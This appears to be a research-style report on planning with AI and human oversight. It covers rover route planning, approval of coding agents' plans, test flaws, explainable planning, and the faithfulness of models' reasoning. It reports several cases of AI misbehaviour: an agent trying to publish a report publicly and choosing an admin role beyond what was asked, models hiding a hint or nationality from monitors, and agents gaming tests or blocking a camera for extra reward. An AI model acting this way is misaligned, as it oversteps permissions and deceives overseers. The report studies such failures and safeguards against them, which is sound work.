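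Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude in this way will halve the time needed to plan a route. Press articles such as *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) repeat the figure as the engineers' estimate. JPL's announcement doesn't include it and mentions only reducing operators' workload in future.

The estimate is a forecast. Anthropic gives no measured times to support it and doesn't specify whether planning time includes reviewing Claude's route. If a route takes four hours to plan by hand and two with Claude, an extra hour for the drivers to check a route they didn't draw would cut the saving from a half to a quarter. Collecting the guidance that Claude needed also took time, although the time per drive would fall as more drives used the same material.

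Two drives can show that the process works at all, but not how reliable it is. If only 22% of routes made this way succeeded, two in a row would still succeed about once in 20 tries. To measure the time saved, JPL would have to time drivers planning similar routes with and without a draft, including the time spent on review. A draft doesn't always save time, as the Blocksworld study with human participants showed.

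JPL can use any time it saves. Between September 2024 and December 2025, the team that operates the rover lost 25 members, or 53.2% of its size according to Maimone and colleagues, and budget cuts allowed it to replace only 40% of them. But a smaller team also has fewer people who can recognise a bad route. Anthropic expects Claude to reduce the time spent on training operators too, which may not be worthwhile if the drivers who spotted the sand ripples learned to do so by planning routes themselves.

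The method was apparently still experimental ten months later. Verma, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, writes in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (2026) that the team is exploring the use of generative models to propose ways to steer AutoNav along a longer-term route. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), published the same month, still describes waypoints as chosen by "rover planners on Earth".

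### The rover's onboard planner

Perseverance has also had a conventional planning program, the Onboard Planner, since October 2023. It decides when the rover should drive, take pictures, heat its instruments, contact Earth and sleep, but it doesn't choose routes.

Before that, people on Earth fixed the time of every activity in advance. They couldn't predict how long each activity would take or how cold it would be, so they allowed generous margins, and the rover was often awake but idle. This wasted energy, because the rover uses more power than it generates whenever it is awake. The Onboard Planner adjusts the schedule to actual conditions. If an instrument is warmer than expected, the planner can start heating it later. If a drive ends early, it can bring forward the next activity or let the rover sleep.

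The planner needs a formal model, which JPL describes as covering time, energy, data storage, heating, which activities depend on others, and which are mandatory or optional. Operators set the lowest and highest permitted battery charge. The model's contents are like the preconditions and effects in a PDDL file, with quantities added.

The results are based on far more than two drives. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols by late September 2025. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, the rover completed 96% of the optional activities, which added about 7.7% to its regular work. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) cites a paper that found the planner has raised scientific productivity by more than 10%. The planner's developers also say it has significantly reduced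 idle time (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). Most of this evidence comes from people who built the planner, but they had two years of operations to draw on.

In those 656 sols, the planner ran its scheduling program 10,688 times, about 16 times per sol. People on Earth couldn't have approved every new schedule before the rover needed it, so the engineers had to check the program instead of its individual plans. They proved that each run ends, tested the functions one by one, replayed plans that the rover had already executed and carried out three limited trials on Mars. Over 150 staff took a training course. Development began in 2016 and the test campaign in 2021, so this work presumably took much longer than setting up Claude for two drives.

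The planner doesn't move an activity once it has placed it in a schedule, so it can leave out an activity that would have fitted if it had placed the others differently. The team accepted this so that the planner would finish quickly on the rover's slow computer.

A planner of this kind is the better tool when the rover can measure the relevant facts, engineers can write down the rules and the same sort of decision recurs thousands of times. Decisions based on battery charge, temperature and time of day meet those conditions. Nobody has comparable rules for recognising dangerous sand in a picture taken from orbit, so people did that work before Claude tried it. In the December drives, the language model handled only the part that required interpreting images. Once the rover had measured the shape of the ground in front of it, AutoNav used a conventional planner to search for a path.

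## Coding agents: approving the plan and reviewing the work

JPL's engineers could spend hours examining a single rover route. Programmers who use *coding agents* now share work with language models in a similar way many times a day, usually with much less time for each check. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands until it marks the task as finished.

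Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent reads the code and proposes a plan, which the programmer approves or sends back. The agent then edits the files, often asking permission before it runs a command. Automated tests check the result, and the agent submits its work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that a colleague can read before *merging* it into the shared code. If the change causes trouble later, someone can *revert* it.

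### Why review the plan first

GitLab, which sells software for managing code, advises teams to put their main human check on the plan. By the time the agent has written the code, it has already settled on an approach, a scope and a set of assumptions. A reviewer can find mistakes in the finished code but will rarely reject it for taking the wrong approach altogether. GitLab also wants a person to write down, before the agent starts, what counts as an acceptable result and which unusual cases the code must handle, so that reviewers can later check the code against those criteria.

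This is sensible advice, but GitLab gives no data to support it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some evidence that people take plans seriously. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. These figures don't show whether users reject the right plans. A programmer may turn down a sound plan after a change of mind, and participants in the study of everyday tasks trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones.

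A bad plan can also do more harm than no plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied SWE-agent, a coding agent whose instructions include a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and test the fix. The agent fixed fewer bugs when the whole plan was removed, and generally fewer still when only the phase for reproducing the bug was removed. With one of the four models, DeepSeek-R1, much of the drop came from badly formatted commands. But results also worsened for the two models that usually reproduced bugs without being told to, and these models skipped that phase more often when the plan omitted it than when they had no plan. Approving a plan that omits a step may therefore discourage an agent from taking that step when it would otherwise have done so.

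### What a written plan leaves out

A plan is quick to read because it omits most of what the agent will do. It may include the step "upload the report to the internal drive" without specifying what to do if the upload fails. In one case at Anthropic, such an upload failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped both actions. A person reading a plan for either task would probably have seen nothing wrong, because the danger was in the exact command.

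Plans also leave out useful work. SWE-agent's four phases don't include running the project's existing tests, which can show that a fix has broken something else. Liu and colleagues found that two of the models often ran these tests anyway. Holding an agent strictly to its plan would have prevented those test runs.

### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

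By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The researchers attributed only a 1.46-fold increase to the AI tools, based on comparisons between developers and their colleagues in the same month. The company had set no limit on what developers could spend on the tools.

The total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle.

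| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The shares understate the change because the total tripled. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, far less than the growth in code to review.

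He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality once review has become more lenient. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change is more informative, and it fell slightly.

The researchers conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, which does not show that the lost human reviews were unnecessary. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, but people may also have missed most of the faults that lead to reverts even before the change, or the new faults may not have surfaced yet. The researchers had no data on outages, on defects that nobody reverted or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

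Reviewing AI-written code doesn't seem to be quicker, either. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than others of the same size, though they didn't go through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

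### The reviewer's hours

Suppose a reviewer handles 40 pull requests a month and spends 15 minutes on each, or 10 hours in total. If the number of pull requests doubles and each review still takes 15 minutes, the reviewer needs 20 hours.

The drafts may also get longer. At the company in the study, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If reading time grows in proportion, a review takes about 26 minutes.

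| | Pull requests | Minutes each | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| Twice as many | 80 | 15 | 20 |
| Twice as many, and longer | 80 | 26 | 35 |
| Twice as many, no extra hours | 80 | 7.5 | 10 |

A reviewer who doesn't have the extra hours has to read about eight lines a minute instead of two or three. Many reviewers at the company evidently saved time by approving pull requests without comment. The number of these approvals roughly doubled, while the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month.

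Each of the 40 additional changes took between 15 and 37 minutes of review, which may well be worthwhile. But that time comes from the reviewer, and the company's measure of success would not have shown it, because its target counted only merged pull requests.

AI reviewers may not relieve the pressure as much as their wide use suggests. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, who reported that AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who had adopted it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume.

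### How often people approve a command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that when an agent asks permission before every command, people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic says users now approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier figure of 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If 99 in 100 are safe, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them. Anthropic therefore tested what people do with a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to *auto mode*, a feature in which a classifier checks each action in place of the user. The published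 totals imply these counts:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89.0%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so the testers would have added only 0.6 percentage points to auto mode. By the earlier formula for imperfect checkers, a tester's approval raised the odds that a command was safe by at most 16%. Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

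Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison, and the testers were not protecting their own files. The test used only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how often auto mode blocks safe commands. Even so, it is hard to have much confidence in a human check that misses six out of seven dangerous commands.

Experienced users are more likely to let a coding agent act without approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Code. New users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy,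 from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. However, people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, which could explain some of the difference.

Other users approve some commands in advance. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without the user's approval each time. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run. Since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, such a rule amounts to approving almost anything.

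### Tests that reject correct code

Tests check code roughly as VAL checks a Blocksworld plan. They run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, and sometimes the expected results are wrong.

Developers of language models long measured coding ability with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code but not the tests. Three software engineers had reviewed each problem before it entered the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 82 (59.4%).

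In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails immediately. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One problem in sympy, the mathematics library, comes from a change that fixed three faults. The tests cover all three but the description covers only one, so models often fixed that one and failed.

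The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a model often failed. If the other 362 had no flaws, the overall share would be about 16%. The engineers were also more likely to find tests that reject correct code, which make a problem look hard, than tests that accept faulty code, which make a problem look easy and so keep it out of the audit. The audit is therefore good evidence of false rejections but provides little evidence about false acceptances.

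OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed, a later OpenAI audit found that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were flawed too.

A team's own tests rarely get this much scrutiny, and the agent often writes some of them itself. Liu and colleagues looked at bugs that SWE-agent fixed only when it had no plan. When the agent followed the plan, it wrote a test to reproduce the bug, got the test wrong, and then kept changing its fix to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped writing the test.

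Such failures attract attention, but a check that is too loose can go unnoticed for much longer, as can a missing precondition in a domain file. Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task.

### From the approved plan to the actions taken

An approved plan is usually just text in the agent's prompt, so nothing prevents the model from skipping or adding steps. The model must attend to a growing record of files and error messages along with the plan.

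Liu and colleagues measured how closely SWE-agent followed its plan in 21,120 runs. The plan came from the agent's standard instructions and not from a person's approval, but it reached the model as text in the same way. Their score combines three shares:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run. Order is the share that first appear in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. An agent that reads the code, changes it and submits the result without testing covers two of the four planned phases. Its coverage and order are both 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so it scores 0.63.

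Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, nearly always went through the four phases in order. The other three models tended to skip the test that reproduces the bug. GPT-5 mini mostly skipped it on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, as a sensible programmer might. Departing from a plan is therefore not always a fault, but the person who approved the plan doesn't find out unless something records the departure.

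Many projects keep a file of standing rules for coding agents, but agents often break these too. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 such rules with the changes agents made and found average compliance of 59.8%. Agents tended to follow a given rule either always or never, so a few trial runs should reveal many of the rules they ignore.

Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, checked both the plan and the actions. Their agents carry out everyday tasks, such as looking up a contact and then deleting it, by calling software functions. In the most careful setup, one language model writes a plan and a second checks that the functions exist, the inputs have the right form and the preconditions hold. The approved plan then guides an agent that makes the calls. Afterwards, an ordinary program replays the calls in order and finds the first one that could not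 run, much as VAL does with a plan.

The table gives results for GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks from each of two test sets, BFCL and ToolSandbox. "Valid" means that every call in the run could be executed.

| | BFCL: task done | BFCL: valid | ToolSandbox: task done | ToolSandbox: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 61% | 69% | 59% | 74% |
| Plan written but not enforced | 78% | 78% | 61% | 82% |
| Unchecked plan guides the agent | 94% | 47% | 69% | 48% |
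| Checked plan guides the agent | 94% | 94% | 63% | 94% |

On BFCL, agents with an unchecked plan finished as many tasks as those with a checked one, but more than half of the unchecked runs contained a failed call from which the agent had to recover. With a weaker model, Llama-4 Maverick, 138 of the 148 successful runs included a failed call. This is harmless in a test, but in real use the calls before the failed one may already have made a payment or changed a customer's record.

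Checking the plan did not prevent every invalid call. With GPT-5.4, 12 of the 200 BFCL runs and 13 of the 200 ToolSandbox runs still contained at least one. The agent may have departed from the plan, or the checking model may have missed a fault in it. The scoring program does not distinguish between these causes, because it tests whether a call can run, not whether anyone approved it. A call that publishes a confidential report on a public site can therefore count as valid.

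The benefit also disappeared in 164 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. There, GPT-5.4 produced the largest share of valid runs, 95%, with no plan. In a separate comparison on these tasks, checking the plan took about three minutes longer and changed the share of valid runs by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a plan becomes outdated as the customer replies. A coding agent's plan could also become outdated when the agent discovers something unexpected in the code.

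### Spending attention where it matters

Reviewers can keep their hours constant by sorting pull requests by risk. The reviewer in the earlier example had 80 pull requests and 10 hours. If 20 are risky, such as changes to payments or passwords, the reviewer can spend 24 minutes on each of those and two minutes on each of the other 60. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, and setting targets for the depth of review as well as for output. GitLab adds that teams find ways around heavy checks if every step requires one.

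The evidence for sorting changes by risk is only indirect. The share of reverts stayed steady, which suggests that some changes didn't need human review, but the company didn't compare review by risk with other methods. Sorting by size would be a mistake, since a single line can open a database to the public.

Approval also works better when it covers a particular action and its target. The same command can send code to a team's private repository or to a public one, so auto mode looks up the destination before allowing it. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks what would be lost. Among sessions that Anthropic had flagged for review, 2.4% of those with auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose the mode themselves and a language model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the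 experiment with the testers. After improvements, auto mode's classifier still missed 7% of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to get past it.

Checks during the work can catch problems that an approved plan didn't cover. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan to SWE-agent every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs, although they could still ignore it. Rezaeian and colleagues propose, but haven't yet tested, running their validity test before each call instead of afterwards, so that the agent can repair a bad call or pass it to a person before the call changes anything.

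If auto mode blocks an agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. People probably pay more attention to rare requests than to the fiftieth in a session, but even testers who had seen only a few requests approved about five in six of the dangerous commands.

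## Valid plans whose purpose the model cannot explain

A programmer can approve a coding agent's plan, and the finished code can pass every test, even if nobody knows why one of the steps is there. The validator VAL wouldn't flag such a step, since a plan can be valid when some of its steps contribute nothing.

Sometimes a model can't explain a step because the step has no purpose, and then it is usually just a waste. Sometimes the step has a good purpose that the model can't put into words, as with a chess program that outputs only moves, and it may be the cleverest part of the plan. A language model can also state a purpose that sounds right but had no influence on its choice, which may hide something that the person approving the plan would have refused.

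### GPT-4's two extra steps

In the four-block Blocksworld puzzle, where the goal is to have orange on red, four steps are enough. GPT-4 took six:

1. Unstack yellow from orange.
2. Put yellow down.
3. Unstack red from blue.
4. Put red down.
5. Pick up orange.
6. Stack orange on red.

VAL accepts this plan. But red was clear from the start, so the hand could have stacked orange on it without moving it to the table.

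Deleting steps one at a time and running VAL again can miss needless steps. Without step 3, step 4 fails because the hand isn't holding red. Without step 4, the hand is still holding red, so it can't pick up orange. Deleting any of the other four also breaks the plan, so by this test all six steps are necessary. Yet deleting steps 3 and 4 together leaves the valid four-step plan.

"To free the hand" would be a true explanation of step 4, since the hand must be empty before it can pick up orange. But this explanation omits that the hand was full only because of step 3.

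Another prompt for the same puzzle required GPT-4 to write a reason for every step. GPT-4 moved red again, this time at the start. Its reason was that red was clear, the hand was empty and red was on blue. Those facts make the step possible but not useful. But GPT-4 was following the form of the solved example in the prompt, so we can't tell how it would have answered a direct question about the step's purpose.

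### Finding steps that a plan can do without

Fink and Yang formalised justified plans in 1992. A plan is *perfectly justified* if deleting any one or more of its steps would make it invalid. GPT-4's plan does not meet this definition because of the red block.

Deciding whether a plan contains a removable set of steps is NP-complete. A plan with six steps has 63 sets to try, and one with 30 steps has more than a billion.

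A faster test is *action elimination*, which Nakhost and Müller described in 2010:

1. Delete a step, starting with the first.
2. Simulate the rest of the plan, and delete any later step that is no longer possible.
3. If the plan still reaches the goal, keep the shorter version. Otherwise, put everything back.
4. Move on to the next remaining step.

Deleting *unstack yellow* from GPT-4's plan prevents the hand from putting yellow down, picking up orange or stacking orange. The goal fails, so the test restores all the steps. Deleting *put yellow down* leaves yellow in the hand and makes every later step impossible. Deleting *unstack red* affects only *put red down*. The hand can still pick up orange and stack it on red, so the test removes both steps, leaving the four-step plan.

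A plan of *n* steps takes at most *n* simulations of at most *n* steps each, so the work grows with *n*². Even for GPT-5's lift plan of 1,729 steps, this is at most about three million step checks, which is little work for a computer.

Action elimination can miss some needless steps because, after removing a step, it deletes a later one only if that one has become impossible. A later step may still be possible but now prevent the plan from reaching its goal. Action elimination then restores all the steps it removed in that attempt, even if deleting the later step as well would have worked. Even a plan with no removable steps isn't necessarily optimal, since a completely different plan may be shorter.

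Whether a step is needless also depends on what the domain file and the goal contain. A rover's stop to measure wheel slip changes none of the facts in a simple domain file, so action elimination would delete it. It would also delete a coding agent's run of the existing tests. Someone should check the deleted steps before using the shorter plan. Leaving needless steps in can also do harm. In the study of everyday tasks, one such step led the assistant to book a television repair twice.

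### What a planner can say about a step

In *Explainable Planning* (2017), Fox, Long and Magazzeni list questions people ask about plans, beginning with "Why did you do that?" They warn against answers such as "because it got me closer to the goal", from which the questioner learns nothing new. It is better to answer with a later step that depends on the one being questioned. Planning researchers call this connection a *causal link*, meaning that one step makes a fact true and a later step needs that fact.

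Causal links are most helpful when the two steps they connect are far apart. In one example, a planner for an electricity network reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure during the evening peak.

For GPT-4's plan, the links look like this:

| Step | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| 1. Unstack yellow from orange | Step 2 (hand holds yellow) and step 5 (orange is clear) |
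| 2. Put yellow down | Step 3 (hand is empty) |
| 3. Unstack red from blue | Step 4 (hand holds red) |
| 4. Put red down | Step 5 (hand is empty) and step 6 (red is clear) |
| 5. Pick up orange | Step 6 (hand holds orange) |
| 6. Stack orange on red | The goal |

Every step links to the goal, directly or through other steps, so the table doesn't show that the plan could do without steps 3 and 4. Step 4 only restores what step 3 took away, although it appears to do two useful things.

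Mahesar and Parsons (2020), in *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning*, use a simpler defence. They justify a step by showing that it is possible and immediately achieves part of the goal. If our puzzle's goal also required an empty hand, this argument would support putting red down but not picking up orange, even though the plan needs that step.

Contrasting the plan with an alternative works better. Fox and colleagues suggest carrying out the plan up to the disputed step, inserting the action the user would have preferred and having a planner work out the rest. VAL can then compare the two plans by whatever measure the user cares about. Suppose the user asks why the hand doesn't pick up orange straight after putting yellow down. With that action inserted, the planner needs only one more step to finish, so the alternative takes four steps and the original takes six. The user can now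 see that there is no good reason for moving red.

The user still has to suspect the right step. The comparison also fails if the planner undoes the inserted action and returns to its original plan. Fox and colleagues consider forbidding the planner to return to the earlier state, but it may still get back by a longer route.

A program can produce all these explanations from GPT-4's plan and the domain file, without querying GPT-4. However, they describe only what each step does, which may have little to do with why GPT-4 included it.

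### When the listener has the wrong picture

Sometimes a plan seems odd because the person reading it has misunderstood the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give the example of a robot called Fetch. To carry a block somewhere, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. Tucking looks unnecessary to someone who doesn't know that the robot can topple if it moves with its arm out.

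An explanation based on the robot's rules may not help a person who is reasoning with different ones. Chakraborti and colleagues instead search for the smallest correction to the person's rules that makes the robot's plan optimal under them. Here the only correction needed is that the robot's arm must be tucked for it to move.

The shortest explanation can fail when the person learns more about the robot. The robot also has to lower its torso before it can move, and tucking its arm does this. If the person later learned of this requirement but still thought that tucking affected only the arm, the same plan would look impossible. Explaining at the start that tucking also lowers the torso would prevent this. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further correction can undermine it, and such explanations tend to be longer.

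This method, called *model reconciliation*, can't justify GPT-4's extra steps. It assumes that the plan is optimal under the true rules and that only the listener is mistaken. But no true correction would give someone who understands Blocksworld perfectly a reason to move red. The method also requires a description of the listener's beliefs. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that this was available as a PDDL file, but one is rarely available.

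A 2018 study, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the idea on people. In the first part, 22 people explained a robot's routes through a damaged building to a teammate with an outdated map. The 12 who could include as much as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps. The 10 who had to be brief mostly gave the smallest set of corrections that showed the route was optimal. Many participants added explanations in their own words, and they were more sure that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

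In the second part, 27 people had the outdated map and judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely possible. They could ask for corrections to the map. Those who asked mostly judged correctly, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

The experiment never tested that trust, because all the corrections were true and every route was possible. When participants got a full or smallest sufficient explanation of the robot's best route, "optimal" was always the right answer, so a participant who believed everything would have done well.

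The robot could also take the route that looked best on the old map, which should need no explanation. Such routes had an average cost of 16, against 5.5 for the robot's best routes, which took an average of 2.5 map corrections to explain. People still asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

An explanation can help people without giving a reason. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, had people search for treasure in mazes while seeing only a small part of them. Those who received written directions from someone with the full map took about eight fewer steps on average than a separate group without directions. Directions such as "go up twice" tell people what to do but not why. The usefulness of a plan's explanation is therefore not evidence that it gives the real reason for the plan.

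### Does the stated reason match the real one?

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by producing likely text. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes what actually led the model to its answer.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether the written reasoning of two models reflects what led to their answers. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When the hint came from information the model was not supposed to have, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

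In another experiment, the researchers trained models in six environments that rewarded a planted wrong answer. The models learned to choose it more than 99% of the time. In five environments, their output disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases.

So if a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, we learn little about whether the model used one. Suppose a model relies on hints for half its answers and mentions them in 25% of those cases. Among the answers with no mention of a hint, 43% would rely on one. But a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. In a long planning problem, it may need the text to keep track of its work, so we could learn more from its reasoning.

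A loan experiment shows that a reason can decide an outcome without appearing in the text. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

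With ordinary training, the model kept nationality out of the text but encoded it in the tone. One applicant was a 38-year-old teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary of her finances was favourable. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary included a warning about "very little disposable income". A person reading the second summary would see a sensible concern about money. The researchers could show that nationality was driving the decisions only by changing it and comparing the results.

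The monitor probably didn't cause this. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its reward, so the model got more reward for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model tended not to mention nationality even before the training.

Models may not become easier to follow as they get better at planning. In September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

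How much a false reason matters depends on what else we know about the plan. In Blocksworld, a program can work out a step's role from the domain file, even if the model's explanation is wrong. If an agent sends a file to another company, the important effects may be outside any domain file, and the reviewer may have to rely on the agent's explanation alone.

### Approving what nobody can explain

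Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers three grounds for trusting a powerful AI system to carry out a plan safely. People may have reviewed the plan, they may understand the thinking that produced it, or the system may have succeeded at many similar tasks. He expects all three to fail for a plan powerful enough to end the period in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

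He doubts that people could tell what such a plan would do. It might contain instructions for making strands of DNA that supposedly code for a protein factory, which could then build a factory for molecular machines. Even after decoding all this, reviewers would struggle to confirm that the plan did what it was meant to do and nothing else.

Soares also objects that a real plan is more like a tree than a story. An AI system might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments and choose its next steps based on the results. Ten experiments with two possible outcomes each would give the plan 1,024 possible courses. A reviewer who approves the plan is trusting the system's judgement at every branch.

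The objection about branches also applies to ordinary plans such as "Find the cause of the bug and fix it", which leaves nearly every decision to the coding agent. The DNA objection is narrower because Soares assumes that an early advanced system could overpower the rest of the world. He admits he has no concrete picture of a slower transition and isn't the right person to assess one. If systems improved gradually, people could gain experience with moderately difficult plans before facing one like the DNA plan.

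Still, Soares identifies a limit to the argument that checking a plan is easier than finding one. VAL can check a Blocksworld plan because someone wrote a domain file that states what each action does, but no such file exists for an unfamiliar protein.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, describes the underlying problem as *inaccessible information*. Some of the information in a model is accessible because people can check it, and some because a model trained on checkable answers happens to provide it too. The rest is inaccessible. For instance, a model might predict what a woman called Alice will say next, and we can compare the prediction with what she says. The prediction may rely on a detailed picture of her thoughts, but we can't check the model's claims about them.

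*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates this with a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there train a model on a few hundred days of observations, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead. Anyone can check its predictions against the sky, but finding out what the model has learned about how planets move is much harder.

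Simply training the model to explain itself may not help. Christiano compares two policies it could learn, one that translates the model's internal information into words and one that predicts which answer the trainer will like. If people can't check the answers, both policies can get the same reward. The second may also be simpler to learn, because the model already predicts what people will say and wouldn't have to learn to translate.

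Christiano points out that refusing every plan nobody understands would mean giving up a large range of things AI could do. If an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator with an argument no physicist can follow, people can either refuse it or approve it and see what happens. He also worries about competition. A company that decided everything by easily measured results would let the quality of its code decline and lose its customers' goodwill, and people who used only information they could check might similarly fall behind AI systems that used all the information they had.

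Whether to approve a plan without an explanation depends heavily on the stakes and on the quality of the final test. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, the game's 37th, that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Approving that move without an explanation would have been reasonable, because the worst outcome was a lost game and the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. When the measure of success is faulty, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a baffling strategy may be a discovery or a way of exploiting the fault, and people may be unable to tell which.

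### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

The method that Farquhar and colleagues propose accepts the loss of some brilliant moves. *MONA* stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", and it changes how a model learns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

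It can therefore learn a strange early step because that step leads to a high reward later, even if nobody understands the connection. MONA drops the later rewards, and the model learns to maximise only

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The model can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps the overseer expects to be useful.

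The researchers tried this in three small settings:

- *Writing tests and code.* The model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so it earned high rewards for bad code. With MONA it earned less by that measure, but its code did better on high-quality tests that it hadn't seen.
- *Judging loans.* With MONA, the model's decisions no longer depended on nationality. Its results were roughly the best possible without that information.
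- *Pushing boxes.* A simulated agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera with one box and then push both in for a double reward. With MONA it pushed in one box.

In the programming and loan settings, the overseer's feedback was the same in both kinds of training, so MONA worked without anyone spotting the bad strategy.

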